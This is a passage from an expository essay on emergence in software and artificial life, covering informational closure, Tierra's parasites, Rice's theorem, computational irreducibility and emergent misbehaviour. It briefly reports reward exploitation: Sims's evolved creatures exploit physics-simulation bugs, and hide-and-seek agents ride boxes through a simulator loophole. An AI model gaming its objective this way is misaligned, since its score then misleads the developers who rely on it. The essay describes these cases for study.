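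However, a second-order case must also be a first-order case, so every doubt about "not programmed in" applies to it too. Showing that a behaviour is useful doesn't remove those doubts, because a hand-written parking routine would have charged the Lego robot just as well as the emergent one. Somebody also has to decide where the system ends and what counts as doing well, and Steels decided both for the rock collection. Crutchfield still describes detecting emergence as inherently subjective in his abstract.

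Dessalles and colleagues use an experiment by Philemotte and Bersini to raise a related problem. One evolutionary program searched for rules that would let a grid of cells do arithmetic. A second program simplified the task by choosing which neighbouring cells the rules took into account. When the second program found a good selection, learning suddenly improved, and the experimenters counted this as intrinsic emergence. Dessalles and colleagues reply that a jump in efficiency cannot emerge. If anything emerged, they argue, it was the selection of inputs, and identifying that requires an observer. The reply seems right, but it does not dispute the measured improvement. Second-order emergence provides a more objective way to tell whether a behaviour matters to the system, but not whether someone programmed it in.

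### When a high-level description stands on its own

Several of these criteria rely on a high-level description without saying what makes one description better than another. One could describe the rock-collecting robots by their trail, or by how many of them face north. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) propose testing whether a description is self-contained, meaning that adding low-level details would not improve its predictions of what happens at the high level.

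Let *X* be the detailed state of a system and *Z* a coarser description computed from it. *Z* is *informationally closed* if, for every number of steps *L*,

*I*(past of *Z*; next *L* states of *Z*) = *I*(past of *X*; next *L* states of *Z*)

The mutual information *I*(*A*; *B*) is the amount by which knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *B*. Its unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. The left side measures how well the coarse history predicts the coarse future, and the right side measures how well the full history predicts it.

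In a simple example, two lamps each start on or off at random. At every step, one lamp, chosen by a coin toss, switches. The variable *Z* records only whether the lamps match.

| Lamps now | *Z* now | Lamps next (equally likely) | *Z* next |
|---|---|---|---|
| both off | match | left only, or right only | differ |
| both on | match | right only, or left only | differ |
| left only | differ | both off, or both on | match |
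| right only | differ | both on, or both off | match |

Before any observation, the lamps are equally likely to match or differ next, which is one bit of uncertainty. Knowing whether they match now removes all of it, so the left side of the equation is 1 bit. Knowing exactly which lamps are on, along with their full history, also removes all of it, so the right side is 1 bit too. The same holds for longer futures because *Z* alternates, so the description is closed.

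Suppose instead that at each step the left lamp copies what the right lamp was just showing, and a coin toss sets the right lamp. Let *Z* be the state of the left lamp. Its history is a string of old coin tosses, which don't help predict its next state, so the left side is 0 bits. Someone who can see the right lamp knows what the left one will do next, so the right side is 1 bit. This description is not closed, because it leaves out the right lamp, which determines the left lamp's next state.

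Some useless descriptions are also closed. Under the first rule, the left lamp switches with probability one half at every step, regardless of anything else. Both sides of the equation are then 0 bits, so the left lamp alone is closed even though it is pure noise. Rosas and colleagues deal with this by grouping histories into *causal states*, where two histories belong to the same state if they lead to the same forecast. The match-or-differ description has two causal states, which alternate. The noisy lamp counts as doing no computation because every history gives the same forecast, which leaves it with only one causal state.

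They also prove that informational closure is equivalent to *causal closure*. A description is causally closed when the causal states derived from the coarse history correspond one to one with those derived from the detailed history. In practice, somebody could then control the coarse behaviour without attending to the details. The guarantee holds only if *X* leaves out nothing relevant. Otherwise the result is a best guess from the available data.

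Closure does not establish whether anyone programmed the behaviour in. The leading example in *Software in the natural world* is a computer executing the command *c* = *a* + *b*, where the value of *c* depends on *a* and *b* and not on the electrons in the transistors. This process is closed, yet it is entirely deliberate. Closure can still repair the weak point in Steels's criterion, by separating descriptive terms that pick out something predictable without lower-level detail from terms that merely differ from those in the rules.

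### Applying the criteria to trained models

The literal reading of "not programmed in" is nearly useless for a large trained model. Nobody wrote the model's behaviour line by line, so all of it counts as not programmed in, including the abilities its developers deliberately trained it to have.

It helps to ask separately whether people specified the result and whether they specified the method. Ronald and Sipper note that the score which guides simulated evolution is usually stated in the observer's language, *L*₂. For example, an engineer specifies obstacle avoidance, and the evolutionary process finds the sensor readings and motor commands that produce it. In reinforcement learning, too, people choose which results to reward and leave the method open. The case that a behaviour was unspecified is stronger if the score did not measure it, no training example showed it and no instruction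 required it. Developers can check their scores and instructions, but ruling out every example in a very large body of text is much harder, so often nobody will know whether a behaviour was specified.

Steels's criterion does not rule out much either, because almost any statement about the model, such as that it translates French, uses terms that are not needed to describe its units.

The emergence test has a similar problem. Ronald and Sipper applied it to neural networks that recognize handwriting and found emergence, because an observer who knows every unit and every number still cannot fully explain how the network handles characters it has never seen. Nobody is "fully aware of the design" of a model with billions of numbers, and the surprise does not fade, so the test gives the same result for almost everything the model does. It is more informative about the technology than about a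 particular behaviour. Ronald and Sipper used it that way when they argued that a company should review its testing more strictly whenever a product contains an emergent component.

Cariani's definition is easier to apply because developers can write down what they expect a model to do before they train or test it, then compare its behaviour with that forecast. However, a mismatch may reflect a poor forecast or an odd choice of measurement, and this possibility is part of the dispute over apparent jumps in abilities as models grow.

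To test for Crutchfield's version, researchers would have to find a pattern inside the model, or in the exchanges among a team of agents, then disrupt it and demonstrate that the system does worse. This could show that the system uses the pattern, but they would still need the training record to argue that no one had asked for it.

Closure could, in principle, identify descriptions of a trained model that are good enough to predict and control it without following every number. Rosas and colleagues cite the opacity of deep learning as a case where a complete account of the components may not reveal where emergent behaviour will appear. Searching for a closed description is hard because the number of ways to group a system's states grows faster than exponentially. The four states of two lamps can be grouped in 15 ways, and ten states in 115,975. For a model with billions of adjustable numbers,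 researchers have to guess a promising description and then test whether it is closed.

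## How have evolving programs made use of behaviour that nobody wrote?

Steels's crumb trail failed the last step of the three-step test because his robots' rules could not change. Evolving programs can change and keep their changes, so they are the natural place to look for second-order emergence in the evolutionary sense.

### When a new trait changes what selection favours

Evolution needs copying, variation and selection, and a computer can supply all three. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual method, in which the computer copies a data structure, makes random changes to the copy, and applies a rule to decide which copies reproduce. Most researchers write that rule as a *fitness function*, a score such as how far a robot walks before it falls. Researchers can also leave out the score and let programs compete for memory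 and processing time, in which case those that leave more copies become more common.

An emergent trait can affect later evolution by changing what counts as an advantage. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) gives the example of algae living before anything ate them. Selection favoured algae that efficiently turned sunlight into new cells. Once one variety began to engulf others, selection also favoured whatever helped the others avoid being eaten. A thicker cell wall, which might previously have wasted energy, might then have helped them survive.

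### Tierra

Thomas Ray, an ecologist, built Tierra to see whether programs would evolve in this way. He first needed a programming language that could tolerate mutation, since almost any random change to ordinary machine code stops it working. His simulated computer had only 32 instructions and used patterns instead of numerical addresses. To jump to another piece of code, a program gives a short pattern of 0s and 1s, and the system searches outwards through memory, beyond the program's own code if necessary, for the nearest complementary pattern. For example, 0001 matches 1110.

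Ray placed a single 80-instruction program, the "ancestor", in a memory that held 60,000 instructions. The ancestor finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, subtracts their positions to get its length, reserves that much memory, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and starts the copy running. Ray had written it to help debug the simulator, and the only ability he designed into it was copying itself. Once the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, generally starting with the oldest and those that had made the most errors.

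Variation came from several kinds of random error:

- one flipped bit somewhere in memory for about every 10,000 instructions executed;
- one flipped bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied;
- occasional faulty execution, so that an instruction to add one sometimes added two or nothing.

A program could write only to its own memory, but it could read and run code belonging to any other program.

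Programs that had lost their copying code typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. Ray shows how one flipped bit can produce them. Flipping a bit in instruction 42 of the ancestor changes the pattern 1100, which marks the start of the copying code, into 1110, which marks the end of the program. The mutant therefore calculates its length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions, so its offspring have no copying code.

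Such an offspring cannot reproduce alone. But its search for copying code continues into neighbouring memory, typically for 200 to 400 instructions. If the search reaches a complete program, the offspring runs that program's copying code to copy itself. Ray called these short programs parasites. They did not damage their hosts, but they competed with them for space and had little more than half as much code to copy. When hosts became scarce, most parasites could no longer find copying code and died, and the hosts then recovered.

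Several more types followed:

- **Resistant hosts.** Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites. Ray put a 45-instruction parasite between two of them and it soon died out, whereas the same parasite and the ancestor coexisted indefinitely. A 51-instruction parasite later got round the resistance.
- **Hyper-parasites.** When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying code, control did not return to the parasite. The code replaced the parasite's record of its own position and length with the hyper-parasite's, and from then on the parasite's processor made copies of the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction.
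- **Social programs.** The survivors were close relatives. Among them appeared programs of 61 instructions that could reproduce only beside others like themselves, because each relied on code at the end of its neighbour to pass control back to its own beginning.
- **Cheaters.** Programs as short as 27 instructions sat between the social ones and captured control as it passed.

### Is Tierra second-order in the evolutionary sense?

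At the start of a run, a program could do better only by copying itself more efficiently or making fewer errors. Once there were parasites, it became useful to resist them, and then to get around that resistance. Code that takes over a parasite's processor gives this advantage only when parasites are present, and a cheater needs social programs to exploit. Ray calls the appearance of these new advantages "pragmatic" emergence, Cariani's term for a system acquiring new criteria of selection, which is very close to the evolutionary sense.

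In one run of Tierra, programs lost the marker at their end and instead found their length by measuring the distance from their beginning to a marker in their middle and doubling it. Random mutation had produced an ingenious method, but there is no sign that this method made anything else easier to evolve.

Ray also compared communities with and without a parasite. He started with hosts of 20 different lengths and switched mutation off. Only the eight shortest survived. When he added one type of parasite to the same starting community, 16 types survived, including the parasite. Because mutation was off, this shows that parasites preserve variety, but not that they help new behaviour appear. A more direct test of that would leave mutation on, prevent programs from running each other's code, and compare what evolved. For hyper-parasites, the result seems clear without the experiment, because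 it is hard to see how they could evolve under that restriction.

It is unclear what counts as "the system" here. Parasitism benefits the parasite and harms its hosts, so it meets the functional sense only if the system is the parasite, or perhaps the whole community. Ray did make parasitism possible by letting programs run their neighbours' code, but he did not write any of these relationships into the ancestor, and each changed what could succeed next. The answer for Tierra at the third step of the test therefore seems to be "yes".

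### Sims's creatures and a score that stays the same

Evolution can produce surprising behaviour without this kind of feedback. In 1994 Karl Sims simulated creatures made of jointed blocks, whose bodies and control circuits evolved together. A typical run had 300 creatures, kept the best fifth of each generation, and lasted 50 to 100 generations.

Sims scored land creatures by their average speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping for legs or a snake-like crawl. Lehman and colleagues recount that he instead got tall, rigid creatures that gained speed by falling over, some with a somersault. Some swimmers twitched small body parts so quickly that errors in the simulated physics accumulated and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Some jumpers knocked two corners of their own bodies together, which triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air. The video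 on his web page, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, includes outtakes of this sort of "cheating".

The twitching is emergent in the functional sense because nobody wrote it and it raised the creature's score. But each creature swam alone and was scored by a fixed rule, so one creature's twitching did not make any new trait worthwhile for the others. Sims had to correct the physics before the runs produced more natural ways of moving.

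He also ran contests in which two creatures competed for a cube placed between them. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their final distances from the cube, the first creature's score is

*f*₁ = 1 + (*d*₂ − *d*₁) / (*d*₁ + *d*₂)

and the second creature's score is 2 − *f*₁. A creature that finishes one unit from the cube, with its opponent three units away, scores 1.5, and the opponent scores 0.5. Pushing the opponent away therefore helps as much as getting closer, and the value of a strategy depends on what the opponent does. In some runs the lead changed hands many times as one side evolved an answer to the other. In others, one side found a good method early and the other never caught up.

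### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI used this kind of competition with reinforcement learning instead of evolution. They trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in teams of one to three. The agents shared a neural network of 1.6 million adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards. The arena had walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes, and the agents could move the ramps and boxes or lock them in place.

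At each moment, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Nobody scored during the first 40% of a game, when the seekers could not move. Apart from a penalty for leaving the arena, there were no other rewards, and in particular none for touching a box or a ramp. The teams' strategies developed in this order:

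| Games played (approximate) | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 million | Seekers | Use a ramp to jump into the shelter |
| 110 million | Hiders | Move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box, then ride the box to the shelter |
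| Later | Hiders | Lock all the boxes before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected locking the ramps to be the last strategy to emerge, but the seekers learned to ride on boxes. This works because the simulation lets an agent push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground, and a box it is gripping moves with it. It is much the same kind of loophole as the swimmers' twitching, except that it changed what was worth learning, because the hiders now had a reason to lock boxes they were not using.

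New problems kept arising in hide-and-seek, but there is little evidence that solving them made the agents better at learning to solve others. Baker and colleagues gave the agents five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. Earlier training on hide-and-seek helped somewhat on three of them. But on a task that required building a shelter around a cylinder, the hide-and-seek agents learned slightly more slowly than a network starting from random numbers, even though they had already built many shelters.

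### Software that assembles itself

Barry Porter and Roberto Rodrigues Filho, computer scientists at Lancaster University, applied the idea of emergence to working software. Porter and Rodrigues Filho, in *Losing Control*, describe a web server that chooses its own combination of modules while it runs. It has two ways of handling simultaneous requests. It can also use one of six caches, which keep recent files in memory, and one of two compression methods, or do without either. This gives

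2 × (1 + 6 + 2 + 6 × 2) = 42

possible configurations. The server tries each for ten seconds, so a full search takes seven minutes. It then adopts the configuration with the best response times and remembers which conditions it suited. It searches again if it meets unfamiliar conditions or if performance drops for about 30 seconds.

The best design depended on what clients requested. Porter and Rodrigues Filho compared four configurations that differed in whether they used a cache and compression. When clients kept requesting the same small text files, a cache without compression gave faster responses than a cache with compression, and the reverse was true for image files. When clients requested many different files, the two configurations with a cache were the slowest of the four.

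This could be seen as second-order emergence or as a search that somebody programmed in. Rodrigues Filho and Porter (2016), in *Defining Emergent Software using Continuous Self-Assembly, Perception and Learning*, say that people specify the goal, such as being a web server, and that the emergent property is the design the system arrives at. Nobody told the server which configuration to use for which files, but people wrote the modules, the measure of success and the search procedure. There are 42 valid combinations, and choosing among them never creates more. New options appear only when somebody supplies another module.

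So the server is best described as a programmed search with a useful result. Tierra could also be called a search, since Ray programmed the mutation and the deletion, but a successful program in Tierra changes what later programs need in order to succeed. This happens only faintly in the web server, where a faster configuration handles more requests and so seems to have a different workload. Porter and Rodrigues Filho treat the effect as a nuisance that makes configurations harder to compare, and they designed the server's learning method to smooth it out.

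### How to measure open-ended evolution

Ray described Tierra's evolution as open-ended. Stepney and Hoverd, in *Reflecting on Open-Ended Evolution*, cite a definition of open-ended evolution as a process with "the possibility for an indefinite increase in complexity". No finite run can demonstrate that, so researchers look for signs that a system is still producing new things without slowing down.

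Counting new types is not enough, because mutation produces them whether or not they are any good. One run of 2.56 billion instructions in Tierra generated programs of 1,180 different lengths, but only 367 of those lengths ever had five or more programs at once.

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, offer a better measure. They give each type a counter that goes up for as long as the type survives. They then run a "neutral shadow" of the system, which has the same rates of births and deaths but chooses at random which types they affect. If no type in the shadow lasts longer than 500 steps, a type that lasts 2,000 steps in the real system probably survived because it was well adapted. Evolution counts as unbounded if new types keep passing the threshold set by the shadow and the total on the counters of the surviving types keeps growing.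 The fossil record passed this test, but the artificial systems they examined did not.

Alastair Channon later reported that Geb, a simulated world in which agents compete and mate, did pass the test. But the test's counters measure survival, so they would not show whether later types were more complex than earlier ones or different in any interesting way.

In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2025) measure novelty more directly. They use a model trained on pictures and text to turn each image of a running simulation into a list of numbers. They then search for simulations that keep producing images whose numbers are unlike those of all their earlier images. This search found grid rules that, like the Game of Life, are open-ended. The method can compare thousands of simulations without a person watching them, but it measures only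 visual differences that show up in the model's numbers.

### Why runs level off

The main finding from decades of this work is that most artificial systems produce a burst of new behaviour and then only variations on it. Stepney and Hoverd say that open-ended evolution is a feature of biological life but is "proving hard to achieve in silico".

One reason programs stop developing new behaviour is that their environment runs out of problems. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their version of hide-and-seek probably has no strategies beyond the six they saw. Evolution can also get stuck at a solution that no small change improves. In later runs of Tierra that favoured short programs, the programs in some populations shrank to 22 instructions, while those in others stopped shrinking at 27 or 30, however long the run continued.

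Growing longer can also be dangerous for a program, because each copy is likely to contain more errors. At Tierra's usual rates of copying error, an 80-instruction program has an error in roughly one copy out of every 12 to 31. A program of 1,000 instructions would average between 0.4 and one error per copy. Ray reports that two communities died out soon after their most common programs grew from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. He suggests that mutations may simply have "melted" their code.

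In Ray's longest runs, however, programs stayed around 80 instructions long for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. They then jumped to between 400 and 800 instructions long within another one or two million. Someone who stopped such a run before the jump would have concluded that it had levelled off.

*Digital Red Queen* (2026) suggests that a constantly changing contest is not enough to ensure variety either. Akarsh Kumar and colleagues evolved programs for Core War, a game in which programs fight for control of a simulated computer. Ray had dismissed Core War programs in 1991 as unlikely to evolve, because random changes nearly always break them. Kumar and colleagues had a language model write the changes instead, and in each round it had to produce a program that could defeat all the previous winners. The programs became better at fighting human-written opponents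 they had never met, but separate runs also became more alike in behaviour, as if converging on one general-purpose strategy.

### Turning emergent properties into parts

Stepney and Hoverd think the underlying problem is that a simulation cannot extend its own vocabulary. They distinguish new things, new kinds of things, and new kinds of kinds. In a flocking simulation, a new bird is only a new thing. A flock is a new kind of thing, but the program has no entry for "flock", so nothing in it can refer to one. An aggregate, the category that includes flocks and ant trails, would be a new kind of kind.

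They propose that a system should turn its emergent properties into parts that it can name and modify. This can go to different depths:

- **External instrumentation.** The program detects flocks and records them for the researcher, but the birds behave as before.
- **Internal detection.** The birds can also sense a flock and respond to it, perhaps by preferring to fly near one. This is second-order emergence in Gilbert's sense.
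- **Full reification.** The flock becomes an object with rules of its own, and might, for example, stop birds from leaving. It can then serve as a component in some further emergent behaviour.

Stepney and Hoverd's design has an observer that looks for new patterns, a "reifier" that adds a definition of each pattern to the running program, and a modifier that changes the other parts so that they can use it. All three can also be modified, so the system could change how it changes itself. Stepney and Hoverd expect that it would need some fixed constraint, perhaps resembling the conservation of energy, because a program free to rewrite everything might destroy itself.

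The paper specifies this design and leaves building a prototype to later work, so it offers an argument but no experimental results. Tierra gives some reason to doubt that naming is always necessary, because hyper-parasites evolved there to exploit parasites even though nothing in the system represented "parasite" as a category. Stepney and Hoverd could reply that Tierra's 32 instructions never changed, so its programs evolved new relationships with each other but not a new language for writing programs.

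The observer looks like the hardest part to build, because it has to recognise patterns that nobody described in advance, among a vast number of possible ways to group the system's states. Stepney and Hoverd suggest that new kinds of observer could themselves emerge, but an existing observer would first have to recognise them.

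## Why can designers who know every rule still fail to foresee the behaviour?

Baker and colleagues set every rule of their hide-and-seek game and still did not expect its last two strategies. Several obstacles can cause this kind of failure, and writers on emergence often confuse them. For instance, people sometimes cite a proof that no general method of prediction exists as if it showed that a particular program is unpredictable. Distinguishing the obstacles matters because more computing power helps with some, better measurements help with others, and a few remain no matter how much one has of either.

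### No single method works for every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost any question about what programs do.

Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A behavioural property depends only on what a program does, such as returning the square of any number it receives. Having fewer than 100 lines is not a behavioural property, because it depends on how the program is written.

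To prove this, suppose a checker could always determine whether a program computes squares. To find out whether a program A stops on an input *x*, someone could write a program T that takes a number *n*, runs A on *x*, ignores the result, and returns *n* × *n*. T computes squares if A stops, and never returns anything if A runs for ever. Checking T would therefore reveal whether A stops, but Turing showed that no algorithm can do this for every A. The same method works for payroll programs, web servers and anything else a checker might try to recognise.

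Wareham and de Haan (2022), in *Viable Algorithmic Options for Creating and Adapting Emergent Software Systems*, applied the halting problem to software that assembles itself, like Porter and Rodrigues Filho's web server. In their version, an algorithm receives a list of requirements and a library of components, and must return a combination of components that meets the requirements. They describe a library with a single component, which runs an arbitrary program and then outputs 1, and a single requirement, that the output be 1. The component meets the requirement only if the program stops, and no algorithm can determine that for every program. So no algorithm can do this job for every library, however much time and memory it has.

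The theorem doesn't show that any particular program is unpredictable. A program that consists of "return *n* × *n*" computes squares, and the proof takes one line. The theorem rules out a method that works on every program, always gives an answer and is never wrong, but engineers can use methods that don't meet all three conditions. Many programming languages, for example, come with a checker that rejects any program that might add a number to a word. It also rejects a few programs that never would, but programmers accept this because it catches every program that would. Engineers can also write a program in a restricted form, or with extra notes, so that a proof is possible.

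Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle one could follow a program until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state. This is usually impractical, since even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. But the theorem seldom explains why a particular program surprised its designer, because it is about why nobody can build a tool that checks every program.

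### When the only way is to run it

Someone who asks about one program with one starting state may still find no quicker way to the answer than running it. This is *computational irreducibility*, and the easiest place to see both the shortcut and its absence is a grid even simpler than the Game of Life. It is a single row of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. These are two of them:

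| Three cells now | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle cell next, Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle cell next, Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered the rules by reading each rule's eight results as a binary number. Rules 90 and 110 differ in only three of the eight results.

Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1. In an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, its next value is just the sum of its neighbours:

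next *x*(*n*) = *x*(*n* − 1) + *x*(*n* + 1)

Applying the rule twice gives *x*(*n* − 2) + 2*x*(*n*) + *x*(*n* + 2), and the middle term vanishes because anything added to itself is 0 modulo 2. Two steps therefore combine the cells two places away just as one step combines the immediate neighbours. Doubling again gives four steps and four places, and ten doublings give 1,024. A cell's value after 1,024 steps is therefore 1 if exactly one of the two starting cells 1,024 places to its left and right is 1, and 0 otherwise. Simulating every step would take 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 updates of the cells that can affect the result.

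Rule 110 has no general shortcut of this kind. It is *universal*, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation that any computer can. A general shortcut for Rule 110 would therefore speed up every computation. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, conclude that Rule 110 is irreducible. At the time, they knew of no such proof for any of the other 255 rules.

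The proof applies to the rule as a whole, and many starting rows are still easy to predict. Under Rule 110, for example, a row of 0s stays a row of 0s. Designers can also still simulate an irreducible system. A software designer only has to run the program before customers use it, unlike a weather forecaster, whose computer has to run faster than the weather. Irreducibility only adds computing time if the test uses the same inputs the program will later receive, but designers rarely know what those inputs will be.

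### Predictable at a coarser scale

Most forecasts do not require predicting the state of every cell. The air pressure in an office, for example, is easy to predict, even though the office contains about 10²⁵ air molecules and, as *Prediction* (2010) points out, each one's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions.

Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for something similar in the 256 rules. They divided the row into blocks of cells, replaced each block with a single coarse cell, and searched for a new rule that the coarse cells obey. The new rule has to pass an exact test. Let *C* be the operation that turns a row into its coarse version. Then, for every starting row,

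*C*(original rule run for *T* × *t* steps) = new rule run for *t* steps on *C*(starting row)

where *T* is the number of original steps in each coarse step. In other words, running the system and then blurring the result must give the same picture as blurring the start and running the new rule.

Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if we group its cells in threes and record a group as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the groups follow Rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 before. Each step of Rule 128 corresponds to three steps of Rule 146. This works because, under Rule 146, three 1s in a row can only come from five 1s in a row. A run of three or more 1s therefore loses a cell at each end at every step, and no new run of that length forms. A run that fills five groups will fill three after one step of Rule 128, then one, then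 none, whatever the surrounding cells do.

Researchers found coarse rules for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automata. They do not know whether the other 16 have none or whether the search needed more computing power.

This may help less with irreducible systems than some later accounts suggest. Nobody has proved that Rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 is irreducible, but its predictable description divides the row into blocks of five cells and records only whether each block is 01010. Rule 110 never produces that sequence, so after the first step the answer is always no. Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call this trivial. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) reports that Rule 110 becomes "a much simpler predictable system", which is true but leaves out that the simpler system never changes after the first step.

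A system can be irreducible as a whole even though part of its behaviour is easy to predict. In one system built to show this, each cell holds a letter, which follows Rule 110, and a digit, which follows Rule 128. The whole system is irreducible because it contains Rule 110, yet the digits are easy to predict. Much software is probably like this. It can be very hard to predict which move a chess program will choose, but easy to establish that the move will be legal.

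When the coarse rule is simpler in kind than the original, as with Rules 128 and 146, grouping the cells has removed differences that affect what they do later. Two starting rows can look identical in groups of three, yet the differences between their individual cells can grow without limit. Whether this matters depends on the question. An engineer estimating the average load on a database can ignore many details that are needed to predict whether one particular record will be lost overnight.

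### Small errors that grow

A forecast can also fail because nobody knows the starting state exactly. The standard example is the *logistic map*, a rule for turning one number between 0 and 1 into another:

next *x* = *r* × *x* × (1 − *x*)

Ecologists use the logistic map, which replaces *x* with *rx*(1 − *x*) at each step, as a simple model of a population that grows when it is small and crashes when it is crowded. At *r* = 4, a small error in *x* doubles on average at each step, although an error at *x* = 0.3 becomes only 1.6 times as large and one at *x* = 0.5 almost disappears. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ grows to about 10⁻¹⁰ × 2³³ ≈ 0.86 after 33 steps. That is most of the distance between 0 and 1, so the forecast is useless by then. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten steps, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

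It is easy to confuse this with irreducibility, but the logistic map at *r* = 4 actually has a shortcut. If one writes the starting value as sin²θ, then one step of the rule gives

4 sin²θ (1 − sin²θ) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ)

so the value after *n* steps is sin²(2ⁿθ). Anyone with a good enough calculator can jump straight to step one million, provided they know θ to several hundred thousand digits. Rule 110 is the opposite case. Anybody can copy down its starting row without the slightest error, and it still has no general shortcut.

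Sensitivity rules out forecasts of the exact state beyond some time, but short-term forecasts and averages can still be good. For example, the logistic map at *r* = 4 spends about a fifth of its steps below 0.1 from almost any starting value. In *On Engineering and Emergence*, Fromm compares such systems to the weather, which we can predict well for tomorrow and roughly for the season, but not for a particular day a few weeks away. He concludes that engineering a system with emergent properties makes sense only if the engineers can predict how unpredictable it will be.

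Identical runs of a program give identical results, so software is hard to predict mostly because conditions outside it vary. Users click when they like, and messages take varying times to cross a network. Rounding also makes software harder to predict. The formulas 4*x*(1 − *x*) and 4*x* − 4*x*² are equal on paper, but a computer that keeps about 16 digits rounds them differently. If two programs start from the same *x* and repeatedly feed each result back into their own version of the formula, their values are typically unrelated after about 50 steps.

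Plenty of emergent behaviour is not sensitive to starting conditions. The routers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory started at random times and still synchronized. Their designers could have foreseen this by considering that synchronization was possible, without measuring the starting times more precisely.

### Too many combinations to try

Designers who cannot deduce the behaviour can run the program to observe it, but the number of different runs grows very quickly. Twenty features that a user can switch on or off give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 configurations. Trying them all at one test a minute would take about two years, and a 21st feature would double that to four. The order of events adds more possible runs, because two programs that run side by side and take ten steps each can interleave those steps in 184,756 ways.

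Nobody can test this many configurations, but some systems need only a few tests. If the features do not affect one another, two tests are enough, one with everything on and one with everything off. If every fault depends on at most two features, eight well-chosen configurations cover all four on-off combinations of every pair. The number of configurations becomes an obstacle when a fault needs many conditions at once and nobody can say beforehand which ones.

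Designing such a system is harder than checking one. Wareham and de Haan illustrate the task with a library of ten components. One main component has three slots, each of which can hold any of four other components, so it allows 4³ = 64 systems. An alternative main component has one such slot and allows 4 more. Only 8 of these 68 systems produce the right output for every input on the list. A designer can try all 68, but a large library allows too many systems to try, so the question is whether a faster method can always find a working system in reasonable time.

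Wareham and de Haan consider only systems that run quickly, so that checking any one of them against the requirements is also quick. This avoids the halting problem, but finding a working system remains hard. They show this with an old puzzle about networks. Given a map of towns joined by roads, the task is to decide whether fire stations in only *k* towns could leave every town with a station of its own or one in a neighbouring town. Wareham and de Haan turn any such map into a software library with *k* places to fill. Each component stands for a town with a station, and each requirement for a town that needs cover, so a working system is the same thing as a successful choice of towns. An algorithm that could always build the software quickly could therefore solve the puzzle quickly for every map.

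Computer scientists widely believe that no algorithm can do that in *polynomial time*, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. This would follow from the conjecture P ≠ NP, which states that some problems have solutions that can be checked quickly but that no algorithm can always find quickly. Wareham and de Haan show that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee a system within a constant factor of the fewest possible components. With one further conjecture, they show that none can succeed with high probability on every library. Adapting a system that already works is also intractable in general, although they find some signs that it is easier than building one from nothing.

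Wareham and de Haan say these results do not mean that software cannot assemble itself. The results concern the hardest libraries, and the web server with its 42 configurations works. Limiting a single feature of the library, such as how many components it holds, does not make the problem tractable, but some combinations of limits do. Wareham and de Haan call their findings "interim guidelines" and ask software engineers to suggest further restrictions that would make the problem easier.

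The results also have little bearing on forecasting. They are about finding a system that behaves as required, but a designer who has already built one needs to know what else it does, and the list of requirements does not help with that.

### Emergent misbehaviour

Much of the behaviour that people fail to foresee in ordinary software comes from interactions between parts that work. In 2006 Mogul named this "emergent misbehavior" and called for research into its types, typical causes and detection. His examples include the Ethernet capture effect, which arises when two busy machines share one network cable. If both send at once, each waits a random time before trying again, chosen from a range that gets longer with each consecutive failure. The machine that gets through first goes back to short waits, while the other is still choosing from the longer range. The first machine therefore tends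 to get through again and can keep the cable to itself for some time, even though the waiting rule is sensible for each machine and looks fair.

Another of his examples is London's Millennium Footbridge, where pedestrians adjusted their steps to a slight sway and so made it worse.

LibreTexts' *War Stories* describes a tree-shaped network. A message for everybody, called a broadcast, travels up to the root, which sends it down every branch. If someone unplugs a cable, a signal that reaches the loose end reflects. The reflection looks exactly like a new broadcast, so the network passes it up to the root, which sends it down again, and the cycle repeats as fast as the network can carry it. An engineer who understood both reflections and broadcasts might still not foresee this loop, because they belong to different layers of the system and usually to different people's jobs.

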